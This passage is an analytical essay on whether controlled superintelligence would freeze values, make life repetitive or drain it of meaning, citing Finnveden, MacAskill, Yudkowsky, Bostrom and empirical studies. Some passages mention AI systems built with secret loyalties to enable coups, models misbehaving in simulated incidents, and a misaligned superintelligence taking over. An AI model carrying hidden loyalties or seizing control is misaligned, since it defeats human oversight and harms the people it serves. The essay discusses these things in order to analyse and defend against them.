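10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

Four or five errors are so rare that they hardly change the total, which is about 1 in 100,000. Larger committees are even more reliable. With fifteen copies, an institution that made one decision a day for a million years would have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of ever getting a wrong majority.

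However, this assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all the copies share, so that in one case in 1,000 they all go wrong together. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,000 cases, a hundred times as often as before, and adding copies doesn't lower that rate. Independence is a fair assumption for random faults in memory chips but a poor one for copies of the same mind, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest.

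Finnveden and colleagues recommend the vote only to counter drift that is effectively random. For high-stakes decisions, they would also give the copies the evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. Using machines from several makers might help, but models from different companies misbehaved in similar ways in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of its 2026 incident.

A shared change of mind isn't always an error, either. If all fifteen copies came to think that the founders were wrong about slavery, the founders might well have been wrong. Resets and supervision would suppress that conclusion as effectively as they suppress random drift. Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods can block changes that come from reflection.

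### What used to cause change

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, and built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. Every later attempt to fix a society permanently has also failed, which looks like strong evidence against lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI could remove many of the causes of these failures.

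Values and institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors have other ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would rule only about four years longer.

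AI would most directly remove rebellion as a cause of institutional change, because loyal machines would neither join a coup nor refuse to put down an uprising.

Abolishing both ageing and coups matters more than abolishing either alone. For example, a ruler might take power at 50, be due to die of old age at 80, and face a 10% chance of being overthrown each year. Abolishing ageing adds less than half a year to the expected reign, because a coup nearly always comes first. Abolishing coups adds about twenty years. If the ruler abolishes both, the reign has no natural end, which makes Sandberg's figure less reassuring than it looks.

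Foreign rivals are harder to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Rivals can also cause change just by existing. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave it a reason to take them up again. AI doesn't get rid of foreign rivals unless one institution comes to dominate the world, or the main powers agree to set up such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that the main powers could set one up if enough of them wanted to.

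New technology also changes values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AI would speed up these changes at first, and they would stop only once nothing important was left to invent or somebody halted research. An institution that already dominated the world could probably survive new inventions, because none is likely to give powerless people enough of an advantage to overthrow it.

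The argument for lock-in therefore depends heavily on one power being dominant. A world of several rival powers, each with its own obedient superintelligence, would probably keep changing, though the changes might include wars.

### Feasible, but not necessarily likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that lock-in is feasible and say little about whether it is likely. They think it possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, or that most people would agree about what is good after thinking for long enough. Even on feasibility, they are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal than that an institution could store its values or defend itself.

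They do give one general reason to expect some lock-in eventually. If there is a fixed chance each century of entering a state that nobody can leave, people will enter one sooner or later. At 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of being stuck would be 63% after 100,000 years and 99.995% after a million. A society could lower the chance by taking precautions, but precautions that worked permanently would themselves be a mild form of lock-in.

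### Who would want a freeze

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would remain after an army adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover.

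A group that took power in this way would have many enemies and few supporters, so it would have good reason to prevent further change. It could use the machines that carried out its coup to stop another. The obvious defence is to ensure that no small group has sole command of the best systems, and to check those systems for hidden loyalties before relying on them.

*What if ASI Leads to Stasis?*, a January 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), discusses rulers who expect to live forever. A ruler with ten years to live might tolerate a 1% chance per year of being overthrown, which adds up to less than 10%. Over a thousand years, the same yearly risk makes overthrow almost certain, so an immortal ruler would have to keep reducing it. A ruler who never expected to hand over power would also have less reason to accept that the next generation might want something different.

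Mortal rulers might want a freeze as well. If AI made politics and technology move fifty times faster, the next thirty years could bring as much upheaval as 1,500 years do now. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who only wanted to stay safe and in charge for the rest of their lives might have to make society much more stable than it has ever been. Making it even more stable could then take little extra effort.

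The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls a related process "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. A government that entrenches itself for a short time may be able to use that time to extend its rule. Its system can be imperfect at first, as long as it improves faster than its enemies do. Suppose a world government starts with a 5% chance of falling each year. If that chance never changes, the government has a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If it halves the yearly risk every decade, it has about a 36% chance of lasting forever.

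MacAskill's paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives this as a reason to think early choices could shape the very long run. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, says the first immortal beings, the settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings could also make those choices last. MacAskill isn't very confident that such events will happen.

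Well-meaning people could also want a freeze. They might want to rule out slavery or engineered plagues permanently, because even one failure could be unacceptable. Governments that didn't trust each other could jointly build a machine to enforce a treaty that none of them could later break. Few people would object to any one of these guarantees, so a society could accumulate many of them without ever deciding to freeze its values and institutions.

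### Freezing by accident

Beliefs might also freeze without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. Users treat the AI as an independent source, so they end up counting their own opinions twice.

In their mathematical model, *n* people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making measurements, which are imprecise but would eventually reveal the truth. The people don't talk to each other, but they all consult the AI. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by a trust factor *a*, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by a trust factor *b*. Everyone converges on the truth if

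*n* × *a* × *b* ≤ 1

and nobody does if the product is greater than 1. To see why, follow one unit of confidence around the loop. With 100 people and both factors at 0.1, the AI picks up a tenth of a unit from one person and passes a tenth of that to each of the 100 people, which adds up to one unit again. With any more trust, confidence grows on every trip. It then grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate and can't catch up. In numerical tests, all fifteen runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value.

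Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so the threshold may be less alarming than it looks for an AI with millions of users. The people in the model also never notice that the AI is repeating their own views.

The team next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and gave them opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people converged near one extreme on all four topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average opinion of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9. But copies of one model share their biases, which could have produced much of the agreement. The simulated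 people also received no new evidence from the world.

For real-world evidence, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations in which 167,062 people used ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages tended to be. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

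If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It did among users of GPT-4, but it rose among users of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Diversity should also fall faster after each new version, because the new version has learned from more recent human writing. This prediction held up better, as the trend in the main measure turned downwards at all three version changes the team could test. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

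Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They can't rule out other causes that changed over the same period, and they want randomised experiments. What they measured is also far from lock-in. The data record which concepts people mentioned, which may reveal little about what they believed, and people who mention a narrower range of moral ideas one month can mention a wider range the next. The study offers a plausible mechanism and a reason to look for it, but it doesn't show that anyone's values have frozen.

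### Keeping options open

A society worried about lock-in could fix a procedure for change and leave the results open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be designed to change only through a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. A superintelligence could then protect elections and free speech without taking sides on what people should decide.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what kind of future they want. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats this as one version of a viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers should climb to look around. A viatopia would have a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range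 of possible futures, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

MacAskill makes more concrete proposals in Forethought's *Better Futures*. To keep options open, people could prevent autocracy after AGI arrives, agree on rules for space, slow the intelligence explosion and make commitments explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty on who owns the asteroids might lapse after twenty years unless its members renewed it, so that people who wanted to keep the rule would have to make the effort, rather than those who wanted to change it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill cautions that these are only potential actions at this stage.

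In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's approach needs a central authority with enough power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. This is a serious difficulty, because anyone trying to rule permanently would need the same power. A government created to keep the peace during a century of reflection could spend that century making itself impossible to remove. The reflection might also go wrong if everyone relied on the same AI for advice, since they might all converge on the same mistake and take their agreement as proof that they were right.

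Waiting can also rule out good agreements. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows the outcome. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of ending up with all the resources in space, and each values resources in proportion to the square root of the amount. A guaranteed half is worth 71% as much as the whole, while the gamble is worth 50% on average, so both should agree now to share equally. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to share. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends limiting how much anyone can stake and allowing deals to be cancelled if people clearly misunderstood them when they made them. These safeguards matter because the people who sign such a deal may be giving away what their descendants would have wanted.

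### Whether a rule that protects change is a kind of stasis

Even a rule that protects change is frozen if it is permanent. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has contained something close to such a rule, a ban on amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Parliament has amended other parts more than sixty times, and German society has changed enormously. A society can therefore have a small frozen part without being static in Deutsch's sense.

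But a procedure is never completely neutral about outcomes. An electoral system has to define who can vote. If a machine had permanently enforced the voting rules of 1800, when most elections excluded women and many excluded men without property, voters could have changed other laws but never extended the vote to the majority who lacked it. Today's rules may have similar faults. If software minds can copy themselves, giving every copy a vote would give power to whoever made the most copies. Giving votes only to biological humans might exclude most of the minds that the laws affected. A machine that permanently enforced either rule would still be a guardian with a fixed value, in this case a voting system.

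Germans can also replace their whole constitution, which people under a perfect enforcer couldn't do. A society could keep that option by making its protective rules very slow, rather than impossible, to change. For example, an amendment could require a two-thirds majority in three votes held twenty years apart. No panic or passing majority could push it through, but later generations could still change the rules they inherited.

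Some risk would remain, because over a million years people would have thousands of chances to vote away their own freedom, and they would need to do it only once. Anyone who finds that risk too high has to make at least one rule permanent. Ord has suggested locking in as little as possible, and the smallest permanent rule may be that nobody can make any other rule permanent.

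## Whether the future would become repetitive

A society could keep its laws open to change and still run out of things worth doing. Much of the worry that experience would become repetitive comes from two essays Yudkowsky published in January 2009. They are about superintelligences in general, so applying them to one that people control takes a further step.

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean the wish for a steady supply of new things to do and learn. But people don't get bored with breathing, which they can't avoid and which supports everything else they do, and they shouldn't get bored with thinking, which can take an immense number of forms. Activities in between, such as replaying one level of a video game, would become tedious even if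 the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky's rough test is whether an activity still teaches you anything.

The companion essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009), describes a hypothetical mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Even a superintelligence with these values would have no reason to see this as a mistake, because it is one only by the standards of someone who dislikes repetition.

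Boredom is useful, but an intelligent agent would not necessarily have it. Any agent has to divide its time between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. Yudkowsky thinks people evolved boredom because it made them explore, and that they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even with birth control. An efficient optimiser, such as a paperclip-maker, could manage without the feeling. It would put a lot of effort into research at first, but as the discoveries became less useful it would spend more and more of its time making paperclips by the best method it knew. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who do nothing but play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while unconscious machines look for a better one.

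### How long it pays to search

A simple model shows how strong this tendency could be. Suppose an agent lives for *T* days and spends each day on one activity. Each activity has a fixed value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent learns the value by trying the activity. The best activity it has found so far is worth *r*.

Once *r* is close to 1, a day spent on something new costs about half a point, because the average new activity is worth ½. The chance that the new activity is better than the old one is 1 − *r*, and if it is, it is better by (1 − *r*)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *r*)²/2 on every later day. Searching is worthwhile as long as

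*T* × (1 − *r*)²/2 > ½

so the agent stops when it reaches *r* = 1 − 1/√*T*.

An agent that lives for a million days, or about 2,700 years, stops searching once it finds an activity worth at least 0.999. One activity in a thousand is that good, so the search takes about 1,000 days, and the agent repeats the one it found for the remaining 999,000. A longer life is proportionally more repetitive. An agent that lives for 100 million days tries ten times as many activities but spends only 0.01% of its life searching, compared with 0.1% for the shorter life.

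Now suppose the agent gets bored, so that each activity permanently loses a tenth of its value every time the agent does it. The best policy is to keep doing an activity until it is worth less than about 0.6 and then try something new. This agent never does anything more than five times, and it tries about 530,000 different activities in a million days. But its average day is worth only about 0.6, compared with nearly 1 for the agent that never gets bored.

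Human boredom often wears off. A commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* points out that eating strawberries every six months may stay just as pleasant. Suppose an activity is worthless for 1,000 days after the agent does it and then recovers completely. The agent now needs about 1,000 good activities and tries roughly 32,000 to find them. After that, it rotates through them, doing each about once every three years. That is repetitive over 2,700 years, but it may not feel repetitive to someone living it. Many people are happy with a much shorter cycle, the yearly round of festivals and sports seasons.

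The result also depends on there being a limit to how good an activity can be. An agent that has found something worth 0.999 out of 1 has almost nothing left to gain. If there were no limit, and activities at least twice as good were always a quarter as common, even an agent that never got bored would spend about 40% of a very long life searching. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best if the agent can find a nearly optimal experience fairly early.

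### Changing worlds and contented people

Another commenter, apparently Tim Tyler, objects that boredom is useful to any efficient optimiser with a lot left to explore. On this view, the only reason the paperclip-maker doesn't get bored is that it has already searched everywhere worth searching. In the model, boredom is useful in this way for the first 1,000 days. The disagreement matters for the remaining 999,000 days, when a mind that values novelty only as a means has no more use for it.

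A changing world would prolong the search. If something reset the values of all activities every 100 days, the agent would spend about ten days of each hundred looking for a new favourite, throughout its life. Rivals could have this effect, because a winning strategy stops working once opponents learn to counter it. Hutter expects competing software minds to use up whatever resources they have and to stay under pressure to improve. But a tightly regulated society, he suggests, might be more peaceful and might have to limit its members' creativity severely.

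A superintelligence with no rivals left would face a much more stable world, since the laws of physics don't change. Competition therefore protects novelty best where several powers remain, which is also where values and institutions are least likely to stop changing. But competition only rewards novelty that helps someone win, so an arms race could keep producing new weapons while people's daily lives stayed the same.

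In another comment on the essay, Robin Hanson questions whether people want novelty as much as Yudkowsky thinks. He writes that many people happily keep winning with the same approach year after year. They may want a new car every year, but to show status rather than to learn from it. Someone else replies that these people don't watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. Both can be right, since a life can look the same from year to year and still vary a good deal from day to day. If Hanson is right about what people want, a fairly repetitive future would disappoint fewer of them.

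### How fragile value is

*Value is Fragile* uses boredom to support the broader claim that losing a single part of human values could make the future worthless. Its other examples are a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, and one that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious of them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts how far these examples generalise. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that they are all rather specific ways of being "slightly different" from human values. Removing boredom entirely is a large change, even if it can be described in a few words. A mind that got bored 10% less easily than people do would be unlikely to replay one experience forever.

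A more general argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations but disagree about the best possible one. For example, someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who wants to minimise suffering will support many of the same charities. With unlimited power, though, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. A superintelligence searches a far larger range of possibilities than people do, so it is more likely to find those where its values and ours diverge.

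Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but notes that the argument doesn't prove it, and that the same argument applies to people, whose values also differ. Some of his friends would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience over and over. If small differences in values destroy all value, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky's future as a paperclip-maker, and perhaps everyone is as dangerous to everyone else's. One could reply that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith considers that a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He thinks many people with such power would create something much better than paperclips. If so, value is less fragile than the slogan suggests, at least for differences as small as those between people.

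### When the users get bored

The argument about boredom applies most directly to a misaligned superintelligence that has taken over, because nothing in its goals makes repetition bad and no one is in a position to object. A controlled superintelligence could be just as indifferent to novelty, but its users get bored. If it plays them the same symphony every night, they will ask for something else, and a tool or a servant will provide it. In the model, the machine searches on behalf of the agent that gets bored.

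A guardian with fixed values is riskier, because its makers have to define boredom correctly in advance. Yudkowsky suspects that human boredom responds to fairly superficial things, such as how predictable or surprising a sight is. If so, a guardian told to keep people from feeling bored could give them endless games that differed only in their scenery. The players would stop learning without ever feeling bored.

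People could also ask the machine to remove their boredom. In the model this raises the value of an average day from about 0.6 to nearly 1, so the request is reasonable for someone who cares only about how good each day feels. Someone who wants novelty for its own sake would refuse, just as most people wouldn't take a pill that made them content to watch one film forever. Under human control, people could choose either. The danger to everyone else is greatest if a few people choose for all, or if those who keep their boredom come to depend on those who have removed theirs.

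People with different tastes may also compete for resources. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* compares people who can enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who need each new Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. If more complicated fun takes more energy, the second group might use far more than its share. The commenter suggests dividing the resources equally and letting the contented players make theirs last longer. A machine that served both groups could divide resources this way without deciding which kind of fun was better.

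### What AI systems do when left alone

Some current AI systems become repetitive when left to themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), a safety report on the models, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that researchers had told to do whatever they liked. Between 90% and 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. The models then typically thanked each other profusely and moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emojis and blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

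Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and did not deliberately train the model to behave this way. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. Anthropic's Kyle Fish, who set up such experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that "every one of these conversations seemed to follow a very similar pattern".

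These conversations look a lot like a mind replaying its favourite experience, and when researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it concluded that such conversations ought to continue. But models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, before it became blissful. Much of the repetition may therefore have come from making models continue when they would otherwise have stopped.

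Later models tend to discuss other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports 200 such conversations for each of seven models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). Mythos Preview mostly discussed uncertainty, and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of the conversation itself, according to *Section 7* of the same summary. New training seems to have changed the subjects these conversations settle on without stopping the repetition.

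Loops between different kinds of model can also lose variety. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a text, another describe the picture, the first draw the description, and so on for 100 rounds. They ran 100 starting texts, chosen to be as different as possible, at seven settings of the describing model's randomness, for 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. An algorithm sorted the 700 endings into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". When the researchers tried 16 pairings of other models, the images also converged on groups of similar scenes.

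The endings were less alike than the number 12 makes them sound. One group consists of domestic scenes and food, and another of landscapes and animals, so there was still some variety within each. The models' task was also to copy faithfully, and nothing rewarded them for originality. When people retell a story from memory along a chain, it similarly drifts towards what they expect. Hintze and colleagues think the machines lose more diversity than people do and suggest rewarding novelty as one possible remedy.

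*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a later experiment of this kind. Similarity between successive images, on a scale where 1 means identical, generally rose above 0.75 from the second round on. This shows that each chain settled down quickly, but not that different chains settled on the same thing.

### One river for everybody

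The future could also be repetitive if everyone had the same ideas, even if each person found them new. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this in more than 70 language models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

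In the most striking example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Even when two answers to a request expressed different ideas, they scored above 0.8 for similarity in 20% to 32% of cases. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. But nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, and without them it is hard to say whether the models are unusually alike, since people might also say that time is a river.

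Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, so two people would both get a river about 65% of the time. The rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the wording of the request reliably produced more variety. If the alternatives are already in the models, users who want something different have a good chance of getting it. The greater risk is that most users never ask for an alternative, because the river is new to each of them.

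### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence against the claim that superhuman machines make human activity stale. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and stronger programs soon became available to everyone. If the claim were true, Go should have been one of the first activities to become stale.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to judge how good each move was, and found the point where each game first differed from every earlier game in their records. The quality of play had hardly changed for 66 years, but after AlphaGo it rose sharply, and players began to leave the known sequences earlier.

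New moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, a move that departed from all earlier games scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, it scored about 0.09 points lower.

Memorising the program's moves can't fully explain why the players improved. The team found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's first choice. It rose after move 20, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

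The data stop in 2021, so players may have experimented for a while and then settled into a new orthodoxy. But the data show that people can become more inventive when a machine is far better than they are. The conditions favoured invention, because players learned from the program that their traditions had missed good moves, and each of them had opponents to surprise. The looping models had neither rivals nor fresh information from outside. People with a controlled superintelligence could end up like the players if they used it to explore, or like the models if they let it choose everything for them.

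### Whether there is enough novelty

People who kept looking for new things might still run out of them. Hutter starts with a world that consists only of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The game has a best strategy, and nobody in that world can be more intelligent than a player who follows it. Two such players always draw. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it would take an enormous amount of computation. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

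Intelligence in general may have a limit too. Hutter measures it by how well an agent would do on average across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but improving minds could approach it. Close to the limit, they would in a sense be alike, differing mainly in their speed and the information they had.

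But a limit on skill doesn't limit the number of games. Hutter points out that it is easy to design a game too complicated to play perfectly, even if the whole accessible universe were a computer. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Even if Bostrom's spacefaring civilisation examined one Go position with each of its 10⁸⁵ computing operations, it would see only about one in 10⁸⁵ of them.

Physics also sets a limit, since a mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states and would eventually have to repeat one if it lived forever. But a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ states, so it could change a billion times a second for 10²⁸⁴ years without repeating one.

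The problem with these enormous numbers is that they include every distinct possibility, interesting or not. Most Go positions are about equally dull. Hutter mentions a similar problem with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book and therefore contains no information. Yudkowsky's kind of novelty depends on how many things are left to learn.

That supply could shrink much sooner. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes boredom, a feeling that technology could remove, from a lack of things that are objectively interesting, which would remain however fascinated people felt. He worries that the most fundamental discoveries may run out. A civilisation can discover only once that species evolve or that matter consists of atoms, and later findings may be narrower. The same happens in a single life. Infants learn that objects still exist when they can't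 see them, and few adults learn anything as important in a year.

This is a serious concern for science, but less so for art or friendship. A late novel can be as good as an early one, and someone's closest friend may be the tenth person they got to know well. Other people also tend to stay interesting because they keep changing, and a commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that multiplayer games stay interesting longer for this reason. Hutter expects minds to become much more varied once people can cheaply copy and alter software minds, for example to design new ones for particular jobs. Everything is also new to someone who has just been born, so a civilisation that had run out of discoveries could still be full of people making them for the first time, unless its members were immortal and had stopped having children.

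### The tedium of an endless life

The best-known argument that life would become repetitive for an individual who never dies comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, a woman of 342. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries, and she is now indifferent to everything. She refuses to take another dose and dies.

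Williams doesn't think she was just unlucky. He argues that an endless life would exhaust what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to raise a child or finish a book. These desires are part of people's reason to go on living, whereas a desire for dinner matters only if they are going to be alive anyway. If an immortal's character stays the same, sooner or later everything that could happen to a person like her, and mean something to her, will have happened. If her character keeps changing, it is unclear why she should care now about the distant person she will become, or whether that person will still be her.

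John Martin Fischer, also a philosopher, replies in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that only some pleasures are self-exhausting. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may have no reason to climb it again. But people return to good food, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and if they space these pleasures out and mix them, there is no obvious point at which they must stop enjoying them. They are much like the agent whose boredom wears off. Fischer also thinks character can change gradually in an endless life, as it does in an ordinary one. Few people at 70 want just what they wanted at 15, but they usually still consider themselves the same person.

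Fischer's reply seems to show that an endless life needn't be tedious, but not that every endless life would be worth living. Repeatable pleasures may not be enough for someone who wants to achieve things. A superintelligence would also add options that the ordinary immortals Fischer and Williams discuss don't have. It might erase your memory of a favourite novel so that you could read it for the first time again. The experience would feel new, but you would still be repeating it, and if the superintelligence erased enough of your memory, you would face Williams's problem of whether the reader was still you.

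If people were in control, they could also choose to stop living. Makropulos lived for more than three hundred years before she gave up the elixir, and trying a very long life would be much less risky for people who could make the same choice than for people whom a guardian insisted on keeping alive. But if Williams is right about categorical desires, people need something to accomplish as well as something new to enjoy. A machine that did everything better than they could might leave them with nothing to accomplish long before they reached Makropulos's age of 342.

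## Whether human lives would lose their meaning

The third claim in the stagnation objection is that everyone would feel that nothing they did mattered, even with an endless supply of new experiences, because a superintelligence would do everything better. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the fullest treatment of this worry. He assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would then be worth doing. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" world, one in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

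### Shallow and deep redundancy

People could become redundant in two ways. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still need to make an effort to cook dinner for friends or keep a garden tidy. In deep redundancy, people no longer have any practical reason to make an effort, paid or unpaid.

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that a century of growth would leave people with little need to work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his warning that mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". Growth continued, but Bostrom estimates in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that people work only about 25% less. They took most of the gains as consumption, much of it to outdo each other. Growth can't satisfy that desire for everyone, because only one person can own the world's longest yacht. People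 might still want a longer yacht in a post-instrumental world, but they couldn't get one by working.

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. His answer, according to Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), is a culture that educates people for leisure and encourages interests such as art, sport, nature and conversation. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* picks out two of Bostrom's precedents for a good life without a job: retirement and the absence of child labour.

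Under deep redundancy, people would not even need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept and an AI could edit new knowledge into their brains. Bostrom suggests that practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, give shape to people's days much as an outer skeleton holds an insect's soft parts in shape. He wonders whether people without these needs would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

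Raising a child shows what people could lose at each stage of technological change. Today a parent earns money for the child, cooks, teaches and comforts, and would be hard to replace. Once machines do all the paid work, the parent loses the pride of being a breadwinner but has far more time for everything else. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* separates this from a more radical scenario in which AI is better at parenting too. A machine might never lose its temper and might know exactly when a child is ready to read. A parent who insisted on doing the work personally would leave the child a little worse off. Bostrom calls this "D.I.Y. parenting", according to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. In what he calls a plastic world, people could also change their own minds and bodies at will. Many parents say that their children taught them patience,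 which people in a plastic world could acquire without having children.

The relationship between parent and child might still matter even if machines were better at raising children. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom argues that replacing a parent with a superior robot would destroy something valuable even if nobody noticed, because the child's relationship with that particular parent would have ended. If so, no machine can be better than a child's own parent in every respect. But the argument applies better to existing relationships than to new ones. If machines had cared for a baby since birth, there would be no earlier relationship to preserve, and the parents would need some other reason to start one.

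### The pessimistic case

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, argues in Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement* that "human beings weren't made to have only hobbies." He distinguishes hobbies from vocations, in which people believe that their work makes a real contribution and get satisfaction as a by-product of that belief. Surgeons find purpose in healing the sick, and they wouldn't find it if they operated only to feel purposeful. Conti argues that nobody can go on believing that their work matters if anyone can press a key and get an equal or better result.

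Suppose a surgeon does 500 operations a year and 95% of them succeed, while the next-best person for the job would have managed 94%. The surgeon's choice of career prevents five failed operations a year. If a machine then becomes available that succeeds 99% of the time, 20 more operations will fail each year if the surgeon carries on than if the machine takes over, so carrying on does harm even though the surgeon is as skilled as before. The example also illustrates that individuals often make less difference than they think, even today, because someone else would have done most of the good.

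Conti adds that people want fields like astronomy to produce astronomers as well as results. He argues that a life devoted to a subject is valuable in itself and gives others someone to admire. He doubts anyone could admire a chatbot in the same way. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who grew up valuing hard work and achievement, describes a similar dread in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. He quotes Bill Gates, who worries about a world that has solved hunger and disease: "What purpose would humans have then?"

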